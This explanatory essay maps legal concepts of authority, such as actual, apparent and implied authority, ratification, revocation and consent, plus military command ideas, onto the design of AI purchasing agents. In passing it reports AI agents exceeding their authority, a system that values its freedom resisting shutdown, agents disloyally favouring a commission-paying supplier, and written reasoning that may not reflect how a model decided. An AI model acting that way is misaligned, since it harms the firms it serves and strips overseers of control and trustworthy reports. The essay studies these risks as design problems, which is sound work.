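# Legal concepts of authority as design rules for AI agents

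## What do authority, delegation, revocation and consent mean in law and in military command?

Authority is a recognised right to act for someone else, or to direct others in their name. Common-law courts developed rules for it over centuries because merchants and companies could not sign every contract in person. Armed forces have their own rules about who may order what and who answers for the result. Lawyers, engineers and military writers now propose applying both sets of rules to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an early commercial example, Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which types and clicks in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Under the proposal, an AI agent should act only on authority that someone validly gave it, within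 the limits of that grant, and only until that person withdraws it.

For example, a firm might allow its purchasing agent to buy printer toner from two approved suppliers, for up to $500 a month, until 31 December. The firm is the principal, the party that gives the agent authority and for whom the agent acts. The suppliers are third parties, as a bank or a website would be if the agent dealt with one. The scope of the grant consists of the product, the approved suppliers, the monthly cap and the end date.

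### Capability and authority

The agent needs a login to order anything, so the firm gives it the password to the firm's purchasing account, which has a $40,000 credit line. The password would let the agent buy a car, even though its instructions don't allow that. An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, and its authority is what the principal has allowed it to do.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards body, Bucci and Lu trace the gap to a difference between people and software. A human buyer with a company card understands that being able to pay for a car doesn't mean being allowed to buy one, and professional norms and personal accountability reinforce that understanding. In software, a designer has to build in the distinction through access controls, authorisation checks and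 limits on scope. If the designer leaves these out, only the agent's capabilities limit what it does. Bucci and Lu also point out that an agent can stay within its authority and still do damage if the principal defined the scope badly. The toner agent could spend $480 on cartridges that fit none of the firm's printers without breaking any of its stated terms.

Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law (the law of people who hold power for another's benefit), who wrote in 1983 that such people can use delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. Much of agency law consists of rules about things an agent could do but should not.

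### Actual authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) is the usual reference for American agency law. It organizes and summarizes judge-made rules, and courts cite it although no legislature enacted it. Section 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal "manifests assent" to an agent acting for it and under its control, and the agent agrees to those terms. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the task. Control distinguishes an agent from someone who merely does business with the principal. A toner supplier, for example, serves a firm's needs but takes no orders from the firm about how to run a warehouse.

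The firm's written instruction supplies the principal's half of this relationship. Lawyers dispute whether a program can supply the agent's half, or be an agent in law at all, because section 1.04(5), as Kolt notes, limits both roles to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. A principal never has complete control, even over a human agent. Kolt quotes the Restatement's official commentary on this point: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands." The same is true of agents built on language models, so the rules that lawyers wrote to govern discretion are the most relevant to them.

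Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way, and this belief accords with the principal's "manifestations" to it. A manifestation is anything by which the principal conveys a wish, such as an email, a job title, or a habit of paying certain invoices without complaint. A grant of authority made in January does not by itself establish that the agent has authority for a purchase in October, because the agent must reasonably believe in October that the principal wishes it to make the purchase.

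Express authority is actual authority that the principal has put into words. The toner agent has express authority to order two cartridges for $180 from an approved supplier in March.

Implied authority covers acts that the principal's instructions don't mention. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's free teaching text *Agency* prints in full, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver whose principal tells her to take a package across the country. She may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. By the same reasoning, the toner agent may pay an ordinary delivery charge, though nobody mentioned delivery. In less obvious cases, deciding what is "incidental" takes judgement that is hard for software.

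Under section 8.09, an agent has a duty to act only within the scope of its actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Because the duty covers only lawful instructions, the agent need not obey an instruction to do something illegal.

### Apparent authority and ratification

Desai and Riedl (2026) stress in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law has three parties because agents deal with outsiders as well as their principals. If only the principal's private instructions counted, a principal could keep the good bargains its agent struck and disown the bad ones. Third parties would then stop dealing with agents, and principals would lose the benefit of having them.

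Under section 2.03, someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that they may act for the principal, and if that belief goes back to the principal's own manifestations. They can then change the principal's legal position toward that outsider, for example by committing the principal to a contract. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. Both beliefs must be traceable to something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create its own apparent authority by claiming to have it.

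Suppose the firm has written to both suppliers, "Our purchasing agent will place our toner orders," without mentioning the cap. In May the agent orders $700 of toner. It has no actual authority for the order, but the supplier has good reason to think it does, so the firm must pay. A car dealer the firm had never written to would have a much weaker claim. Singapore Law Watch, a guide to Singapore law, explains that doing business would cost much more if every seller had to check an agent's real instructions before each sale. The same reasoning would apply, perhaps with more force, to a supplier's website that receives thousands of automated orders a day.

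A neighbouring rule, section 2.05, covers a principal who has made no manifestation. If a firm carelessly lets a supplier believe that a program buys on its behalf, or notices the belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, the firm can be liable for the supplier's resulting losses. A firm that sees strange orders going out in its name is therefore better off writing to the recipients than waiting.

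Ratification authorizes an act retroactively. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes section 4.01(1), which defines ratification as the "affirmance of a prior act done by another," giving the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Suppose the toner agent orders $300 of cartridges from a third supplier, one the firm has never approved or contacted, and the purchasing manager sees the order and confirms it. The law then treats the purchase as though the agent had authority for it from the start.

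The manager has to know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager who clicks "approve all" on forty invoices, one of which hides a yearly renewal clause, has arguably not ratified that clause. Ratification also requires that the person who acted did so, or claimed to do so, as the principal's agent, so a principal cannot ratify an act merely because it benefits from it. In the case that the American Law Institute reports, a company named AC Referral had sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the recipient argued that five other businesses had ratified the message. The court applied this rule from the Restatement and rejected the argument.

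In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its chief drafter), calls the doctrine useful in practice and "somewhat ragged" in theory. Its practical use is attractive to a designer because it lets a firm retroactively authorize an agent's overreach when the result is welcome, but it does not prevent the overreach.

### Sub-delegation and termination

Delegation is giving another person or system authority to act on one's behalf, and sub-delegation is when an agent passes some of that authority to another agent. Section 3.15 allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By default, then, an agent does the work itself. Kolt writes that it may hand work on when something the principal said or did gives it reason to believe that the principal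 agrees, or when an unforeseen emergency requires action to protect a principal the agent cannot reach. Running low on toner is not such an emergency, so the toner agent should have the firm's agreement before it passes the ordering to a second AI agent that specialises in finding discounts.

In section 3.06, the American Law Institute lists several ways actual authority can end. The parties may have agreed when it will end, as with the toner agent, whose authority expires automatically on 31 December. The principal may die or, if it is a company, cease to exist. Or the principal may revoke the authority, which means withdrawing it before it would have ended by itself. Section 3.10 lets a principal revoke despite any agreement with the agent to the contrary, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If the firm cancels the grant at noon on 1 October and the message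 reaches the agent at three, the agent still has actual authority to place an order at two.

One exception is a "power given as security," which protects its holder or a third person. For instance, a lender may have the power to sell pledged goods if the borrower defaults, and the borrower cannot ordinarily revoke that power at will. The toner agent has no such power, and an AI agent that serves only its principal does not need a power that its principal cannot revoke.

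Authority can also end without anyone announcing it. Under section 3.09, it terminates when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the firm gets rid of its last printer in August, a sensible human buyer stops ordering toner, even though the authority to spend $500 a month was set to run until 31 December. A program can easily check whether that date has passed, but recognizing that a firm without printers no longer wants toner is a different kind of task.

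Under Section 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends. It lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A firm that revokes the toner agent's authority but forgets to tell the suppliers may therefore have to pay for toner the agent orders afterward.

### Consent

Consent is a person's valid agreement to an act that would otherwise wrong them or lack effect. It overlaps with authority because the principal's assent creates the agency relationship, but it can also permit acts within that relationship that would otherwise be disloyal. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business (section 8.02). Section 8.06 allows this, and several other kinds of otherwise disloyal conduct, if the principal consents and certain conditions are met. The agent must act in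 good faith, disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement, and otherwise deal fairly. The principal may waive disclosure of facts that it already knows or does not wish to know. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so a blanket "I agree to whatever you do" is not enough.

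Suppose an approved supplier offers the company that built the toner agent a 3% commission on every order. If the agent favors that supplier, the firm's original instruction does not cover the arrangement, even though every purchase stays under $500. Someone would have to tell the firm about the commission, and the firm would have to accept it.

Consent may also have to come from people other than the principal. The firm can authorise its agent to have toner delivered to the office, but it cannot authorise a charge to an employee's private credit card unless the employee agrees, because the card is not the firm's.

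### Permission and legal power

The word "authority" has been used here for two different things, and in cases of apparent authority one is present without the other. The standard tool for separating them is the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, chiefly *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913). In the later book edition, *Hohfeld on Rights* (Hohfeld, 1919), he complained that lawyers assume they can reduce every legal relation to rights and duties. Trusts, options and escrows do not fit that scheme, and agency does not fit it well either.

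Hohfeld sorted legal relations into pairs, so that each person's position matches one held by someone else. A permission, which he called a privilege, means that the holder has no duty to refrain from an act and the other party has no right to have them refrain. Walking across your own field exercises a permission and changes nobody's rights. A legal power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act. Its counterpart is a liability, which here means that another person's legal position is open to change. Signing a contract exercises a power because it gives the supplier, for example, a claim to $180 that it did not have before.

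Permission concerns whether the agent may do an act, and power concerns whether the act has legal effect. The toner agent has both when it places an ordinary order in March, so the distinction makes no practical difference to that order.

Under apparent authority, an agent can have the power to bind its principal without having permission to do so. In June the firm falls out with one of its suppliers and tells the agent to stop ordering there, but doesn't tell the supplier. The agent orders anyway. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty in section 8.09. The order still binds the firm, because the supplier reasonably relied on what the firm had told it earlier.

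An agent can also have permission without power, though this is less familiar. Under section 3.02, if the law requires a signed written record of an agent's authority to make a certain contract, an agent without one generally cannot bind the principal. If a manager tells the agent by voice to sign such a contract, the agent does what the firm wants and wrongs nobody by signing. But the firm is not bound unless the other side has relied on the contract in a way that leads a court to enforce it. Similarly, under section 3.04(3), if the principal must perform a duty personally, an agent's performance does not count as the principal's, even if the principal is happy for the agent to do it.

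"Permission" has no strict legal meaning for a program that cannot owe duties, because it cannot breach them. Desai and Riedl suggest reading the law of agency as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. On that reading, a designer can still use a missing permission to identify what the agent should not do. Power does not raise this problem, because its effects fall on the firm and the supplier, which are legal persons.

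A firm has to manage an agent's permission, power and capability, and different measures act on each. Telling the agent to stop ordering removes its permission. Telling the suppliers that it may no longer order removes the power that rested on their belief that it was authorized. Changing the password removes the capability. A firm that only tells the agent to stop is relying on it to obey. Changing only the password may leave the agent another way to order, such as an email account that the suppliers still trust.

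### The military concepts

Armed forces have a practical interest in the same problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States Department of War launched "Agent Network," which is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An officer who receives those options works under military doctrine, which differs in emphasis from commercial agency law. Agency law is concerned mostly with who pays, while military doctrine is concerned with keeping action coherent and lawful when the people who gave the orders are far away and the situation has changed.

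Command is the lawful authority to direct forces, including deciding what they will do. An officer holds it by rank or appointment. Control means monitoring what the forces actually do and correcting it. In the toner firm, the manager who sets the $500 cap exercises something like command, and the dashboard where she watches the spending is a means of control. Control can be good even when command is poor, for example when everyone can see exactly how a badly chosen plan is going.

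A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains responsible for the result. A colonel who lets a captain decide when to move a convoy still answers to the general if the convoy gets lost. The captain also answers for his own decisions. By the same principle, a purchasing manager who lets software order toner would still answer to her director for what it bought.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired outcome, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. For the toner agent it might read: "Keep the office able to print until the end of the year, at a reasonable price." If both suppliers ran out of the usual cartridge, the agent could use this statement to choose a compatible one from the same suppliers, but not to add a third supplier to the list. Intent helps a subordinate choose among permitted acts, and its value depends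 on whether the subordinate can tell the purpose from the limits.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and how a force may use force. They often set tighter limits than the law does, for political or tactical reasons, and they cannot permit what the law forbids. Many require a higher commander's approval for certain actions. The rules narrow a soldier's permission to use a rifle without removing the capability. Similar rules for the toner agent would let it spend up to $200 freely, require a manager's approval for purchases between $200 and $500, and forbid anything above that.

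The last idea sets a limit on obedience. Soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders and a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful ones, those whose illegality would be obvious to any person of ordinary sense, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Because the illegality must be manifest, a soldier doesn't have to settle doubtful points of law under fire, but someone who must have known an order was illegal can't use obedience as an excuse. If the manager told the toner agent to issue fake invoices so that the firm could hide money from the tax office, the order would be manifestly unlawful. An instruction that might breach some clause of an import rule is a much harder case, under a soldier's rule as well as a program's.

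The table turns each of these concepts into the question that someone designing an AI agent would have to answer.

| Concept | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Express authority | Who granted this, and in what words? |
| Implied authority | How far does the grant reach beyond its words? |
| Apparent authority | What has the principal led outsiders to believe the agent may do? |
| Ratification | Who can approve an act afterwards, and what must that person know first? |
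| Sub-delegation | May the agent pass the task on, and who answers for the helper? |
| Termination and revocation | Does the grant still hold at the moment of acting, and who has notice if it does not? |
| Consent | Who else must agree, and to what exactly? |
| Permission and legal power | Would the act be a wrong, and would it change anyone's rights? |
| Command and control | Who decides, who watches, and who stays responsible? |
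| Commander's intent | What is the task for, if the plan no longer fits? |
| Rules of engagement | Under what conditions may the agent take this step, and when must it ask? |
| Manifestly unlawful orders | Which instructions must the agent refuse, whoever gives them? |

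## Is an AI agent an agent in law, and does the answer matter for its design?

Under present American law, the toner agent is not the firm's agent. The Restatement's commentary on section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and denies that they can be principals or agents. Kolt points out that the commentary limits this to "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later, and that it cites only one article in support and none of the earlier work on the other side. Most legal scholars still seem to accept the conclusion. The conclusion has little effect on whether the firm must pay for an ordinary toner order. It matters more when the agent orders something it shouldn't have, and when a designer is deciding which rules of agency law to copy.

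### Why lawyers call it a tool

DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, has held this view for at least twenty years. In a 2006 article that Kolt cites, she compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. DeMott accepts that the new systems can finish tasks without continuous supervision, but she still calls such a system "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

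Her reason is that agency is a continuing relationship to which two persons consent. The agent is also liable for losses it causes to the principal or to third parties, so it must have assets of its own. The toner agent can produce the words "I agree", but it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. A more capable model wouldn't change this because, as Mik puts it, legal capacity comes from a decision of the legislator, not from computing power.

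Scholars who disagree usually start from what the program does. Kolt cites Fischer, who argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a principal uses it like one. Scherer adds that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to go against their instructions. Kolt also mentions a compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the program becomes more autonomous. That is a fair answer to the objection that programs are too simple to be agents, but it doesn't answer DeMott, because greater autonomy doesn't give a program property.

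A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, but it is doubtful that this would achieve much. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years non-human legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Even if a statute made the toner agent a person, someone would still have to decide which human answers for it. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) likewise concludes that courts can give legal effect to what an AI system does, and keep people responsible, without making the system a person. Proposals for "law-following AI" go further by placing some legal duties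 on the system itself.

### How a program can bind a firm without being its agent

Long before language models, the Uniform Law Commission addressed automated orders in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute it published in 1999. Every US state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, such a program is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The official comments treat it as a tool and apply the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

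Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human being can also form one, for example when a customer clicks a button that she knows will complete a purchase. So if the toner agent sends a $180 order to a supplier's ordering system at three in the morning, and the system accepts it, the two firms have a contract regardless of whether the toner agent consented to anything or what it reasonably believed.

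Section 14 rules out the objection that no human minds met, but it doesn't determine whose order it was. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the supplier may prove this in any way, such as by showing that the order came through the firm's password-protected account. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and modify their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

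A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, held the operator liable on a different legal basis. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the airline issued his ticket. It also linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduced rate after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused.

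Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation. For this tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, the claimant must show that someone who owed him a duty of care carelessly told him something inaccurate, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

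The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, without buying or selling anything. The claim also depended on carelessness, so an airline that had taken reasonable care over its chatbot might have won. A supplier suing under a contract for the price of toner wouldn't have to prove that the firm was careless.

### Who bears the loss when the agent goes too far?

Whether a court calls the toner agent an agent or a tool makes almost no difference for a routine order, because the firm pays either way. But suppose the agent misreads an email and orders a $9,000 laser cutter from a manufacturer that has never dealt with the firm.

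If agency law applied, the firm would have a good defence. The agent had no actual authority, and the firm had told the manufacturer nothing that could create apparent authority. If the buyer were human, the manufacturer could normally sue them, because section 6.10 makes people liable when they claim an authority to contract that they lack. But the toner agent has no money, so the manufacturer would bear the loss. If the agent is a tool, the firm itself sent the order, using its own software and account. The firm could not escape the order by pointing to its private instructions to that software, just as it could not by pointing to a typing error, unless the manufacturer had reason to notice the mistake.

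Treating AI agents as agents in law would sometimes protect the firms that deploy them and disadvantage the people who deal with them. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency stops being useful just where AI systems become most problematic, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority.

DeMott still keeps a place for apparent authority. According to Mik, DeMott thinks it can provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it could act on that person's behalf. A supplier who receives an odd order can't see the agent's instructions or tell whether the software has malfunctioned, so the firm using the agent shouldn't be able to rely on either to avoid liability.

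Mik has two doubts about applying apparent authority to AI systems. If the system is a tool, its user is liable anyway and the doctrine adds nothing. The doctrine also requires a third party who perceives a principal and a separate entity acting for it. Mik isn't sure that anyone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't distinguish the chatbot from the airline. The doctrine would fit even less well if customers couldn't see the software, or if both parties were AI agents.

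Mik's second doubt is convincing for a seller's bot on the seller's own site. It is weaker for the toner agent, because the firm wrote to both suppliers that "our purchasing agent" would place its orders. Someone at the supplier who read that letter could well think of the agent as separate from the firm and have a view about what it was allowed to buy. If the letter had also mentioned the $500 monthly cap, the supplier could not reasonably believe that a $700 order was authorised. On the tool view, the same letter would give the supplier reason to suspect that the order was a mistake. On either view, the firm benefits from telling the suppliers the limits.

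### Borrowing the rules without the legal status

A legal doctrine can serve as a design specification even where it has no force as law. A firm can program its software to order only from approved suppliers because agency law requires this of human buyers, or because someone in the purchasing department thought of it, and the software works the same way in both cases.

Desai and Riedl read agency law as such a specification, but they argue that applying it directly is not the best way to understand AI agents, let alone manage them. They ask instead which engineering methods could deal with problems such as agents exceeding their authority or going rogue. Kolt also uses agency law to find problems and leaves aside whether it applies to AI agents. The main problems he finds are that an agent knows things its principal doesn't, has to use discretion, and may not act in the principal's interest.

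DeMott warns that borrowing legal terms selectively can detach them from the rules that give them meaning. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and colleagues, lists four mistaken beliefs that users may form as a result: that an AI agent is their agent in law, that it is more loyal than a person because it has no interests of its own, that applying agency law to it would make it loyal, or that it owes them the same fiduciary duties as a human agent. Suppose a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The AI agent seems to be working for the traveller, but Cheong and colleagues classify the traveller as at best a third party. A toner supplier could likewise offer the firm a "personal buying assistant" that works for the supplier.

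Agency law also relies on human motives more than its wording suggests. Kolt describes three ways of controlling an agent, and all of them work poorly on software. Incentives, such as a share of the profits, work only if the agent wants money. A designer could try to give an AI agent that desire, but an agent that cared about its own wealth would have the very conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. Incentives also don't prevent many important failures. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy usually does so because it lacks competence, which a bonus wouldn't improve.

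Monitoring is hard when a program acts faster than people can follow and does things nobody expected. If a manager has to check every step, the firm loses most of the benefit of automation. The firm could use a second AI agent to watch the first, but the second might have the same faults. Someone also has to act on the problems that monitoring finds.

Enforcement depends on dismissal, legal penalties and loss of reputation. Current AI agents don't by default value money, freedom or reputation, so threatening these has no obvious effect. Kolt warns that a system built to value its own freedom might resist being shut down. The firm can still dismiss an agent by switching it off, but this may be expensive if the agent is running something important.

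These problems arise in acting against the program itself, but the companies that build and sell it, and the firm that uses it, do have assets and reputations. Software can include rules that describe what an agent may do, whereas a rule that works by threatening the agent has to be aimed at these companies instead.

### Authority

The rules about scope transfer best, because a designer can write many of them as conditions on an act. Desai and Riedl emphasise application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. Suppose the toner agent can order only through the firm's purchasing server, whose API accepts only two supplier codes and rejects any order that would take the month's total above $500. The agent can compose an order to a third supplier, but the server won't process it.

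A human buyer, by contrast, can still use a third supplier even though Section 8.09 forbids it, and the firm's remedy comes afterwards. Desai and Riedl therefore call the engineering approach "arguably stronger" than legal discipline. This seems right for orders that go through the API, but the approach does not stop an agent that also has an email account from writing to a supplier directly.

The API also checks only what a designer has turned into a field or a number. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* column by Geoffrey Fowler, whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A server that checked the payment card and the product code would probably have accepted that order. Explicit limits on authority therefore carry over to an API very well, but limits that depend on what the principal would reasonably want do not carry over in the same form.

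### Loyalty

Loyalty is much harder to turn into rules for software, though it can be done for some of its content. Under section 8.05 an agent may not use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's, so the toner agent shouldn't tell a supplier the highest price the firm would pay. A designer can write that rule, and a tester can try to get the agent to break it.

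But the duty of loyalty exists mainly to restrain an agent's self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have any. An AI agent is more likely to act against its user because of somebody else's interest. Cheong and colleagues describe several parties that shape its behaviour at once: the company that trains the model sets its internal parameters, the company that hosts it adds system instructions, a developer adds further prompts and tools, and the user makes a request. They conclude that undivided loyalty to the user is impossible unless someone overrides the safeguards, and that overriding them would produce an "AI henchman" that carries out even illegal commands. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks that agency law lacks adequate tools for hidden principals like these, but would rather adapt the law than abandon it.

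Desai and Riedl are more hopeful. They find that value alignment, the practice of training AI systems to act according to human values, leaves out fiduciary loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want computer scientists to add these concepts.

The disagreement is partly about what loyalty requires. Because the law doesn't require agents to follow unlawful instructions, a safety rule that stops the toner agent from forging invoices doesn't make it disloyal to the firm. But the agent is disloyal if a rule makes it prefer whichever supplier pays the provider a commission. An auditor could test for this by giving the agent identical offers from two suppliers and moving the commission from one to the other. If the agent's choice changes with the commission, the provider has divided the agent's loyalty for profit. A designer can therefore borrow the rules on conflicts of interest without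 promising undivided loyalty.

The provider still has to be the one that owes the duty. Cheong and colleagues point out that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability or require arbitration, and that the parties to an agency relationship can change many of its duties by contract. The provider may therefore have promised no loyalty, even if a firm assumes its purchasing agent is loyal because agents are supposed to be.

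### Disclosure

Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts the agent knows, or should know, that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. If a supplier tells a firm's human buyer that a batch of cartridges leaks, she has to tell the firm.

Kolt finds this duty hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent "knows", and researchers can't yet reliably establish what a language model knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. But a designer can make an AI agent record every message it receives and every order it places, which few human buyers would do. Developers can also often read the reasoning steps that the model writes out, although Kolt cautions that these may not reflect how it reached its decision. The duty therefore applies fairly well to AI agents if the designer restates it in terms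 of what the system received and did. For example, a firm can use the records to check, at least afterwards, whether an agent followed the instruction "Report any supplier message about defects", but it can't check compliance with "Report everything you know that matters" in the same way.

Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. If the toner agent were an agent in law, the firm might count as knowing about the leaking cartridges even if no employee had read the message. Mik reports DeMott's suggestion that this rule could simplify litigation over opaque AI systems, but is wary of it. A firm could be treated as knowing everything its software had processed or might have inferred, and what a neural network stores in its weights is hard to extract.

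Ordinary messages pose a problem for the firm whether or not the law treats its AI agent as an agent. Section 15 of UETA treats an electronic message as received once it enters a system the recipient has designated for such messages, in a form that system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt isn't the same as knowledge, but a firm that lets an AI agent handle its supplier mail has good reason to have the agent forward warnings to a person.

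Desai and Riedl also propose that AI agents explain themselves after a mistake and before they act. If an agent said "I am ordering model 12 cartridges because the office printer takes model 12", a manager who knew that the printer takes a different model could stop the purchase.

### Liability

An AI agent can't be liable in any useful sense. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, and that US law hasn't settled which human or company should answer for it. Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be a subagent either, because it has no assets.

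If courts applied agency law's rules on a principal's liability to AI, operators could reduce their liability by controlling their systems less. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver, who notes that a person's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control they have over the agent. Kolt would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the toner example, this might be the provider if the model regularly misreads emails, and the firm if it chose a model that the provider had described as unsuitable for purchasing.

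The tool view also has difficulties when someone is harmed outside a contract. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings when the AI is used purely as a tool. But when an AI agent plans over many steps, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. When the person and the system plan together, the paper uses the control test that courts use for independent contractors.

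One rule of agency liability does transfer to AI agents, because it concerns the principal's own conduct. A principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The toner firm gave its agent a password to an account with a $40,000 credit line when the agent needed only $500 a month. Under such a rule, a court could ask why the firm hadn't opened a separate account with a lower limit.

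## How far does an instruction reach, and do present agents stay within it?

A $500 limit on the firm's account would stop the toner agent from buying a laser cutter, but it would leave many smaller questions open. In September, for example, both approved suppliers might run out of the office's usual cartridges, which cost $180 a pair, while one of them has a compatible pair from another maker for $240. If the agent has bought nothing else that month and the firm didn't specify a brand of toner, the order would break none of the stated limits. Whether the agent may spend the extra $60 depends on its implied authority, which is the authority a principal grants without stating it.

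### The test for implied authority

Implied authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands, and section 2.02 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's reprint, defines what is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise, it must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, any circumstances it has notice of, and its duty of loyalty. Its view of the principal's purpose must also be reasonable, which means it must fit what the principal has said or done and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances of the appointment.

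The test applies at the time the agent decides how to act. If buying the substitute was reasonable given what the agent knew in the morning, the purchase stays authorised even if the usual cartridges come back into stock that afternoon.

For software, a practical version of the test is whether a careful human buyer with the same information would have believed the firm wanted the purchase. If the office has one cartridge left and a large report to print on Friday, she probably would, because spending $60 more serves the firm's purpose of keeping the office printing. If there are four cartridges in the cupboard and the supplier expects the usual brand on Monday, she would wait. The product, price and supplier are the same in both cases, so a program that checks only the order can't tell them apart.

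The answer also changes if the agent knows more about what the firm wants. The manager might have written in April that the firm uses only the printer maker's own cartridges, because others void the warranty. The agent would then know what she means by "toner" and would have no authority to buy the substitute, however sensible the purchase looks. Implied authority can't override an express limit either. If the agent had already spent $300 that month, the $240 order would bring the total to $540, and the agent couldn't reasonably believe that the firm wanted to exceed its own $500 cap.

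An agent in doubt can ask, because a principal may give new instructions at any time. A reasonable buyer would arguably consider whether someone is available to answer. She has less excuse for guessing during office hours, with the manager at the next desk, than late at night just before the report is due.

Authority to sign a contract may not cover every term in it. Open Casebook gives the example of a man whose agent buys first-edition gaming books for him. The agent may sign an ordinary purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied the buyer at school and has slipped in a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case, the agent has no authority to sign that. In a real case from 2018, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that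 the lawyer had signed as part of a hospital admission form.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result for some homeowners whose roofers had bought shingles for them. As the American Law Institute reports, the manufacturer had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging that the roofers opened. The court treated accepting those terms as incidental to buying the shingles. By the same reasoning, the toner agent probably has authority to click "accept" on a supplier's ordinary terms of sale, even if they require arbitration of disputes about toner. It probably lacks authority to accept a clause that gives up the firm's claims about something unrelated. The agent would have to read and understand the terms to tell which kind of clause it is accepting.

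### Underspecified goals

AI researchers have a similar problem. A developer or user gives an AI agent an objective, but in a complicated environment nobody can write down every constraint on how the agent should pursue it. Researchers call such an objective incomplete or underspecified. For example, an agent told only to find the cheapest toner might buy cartridges that expired two years ago.

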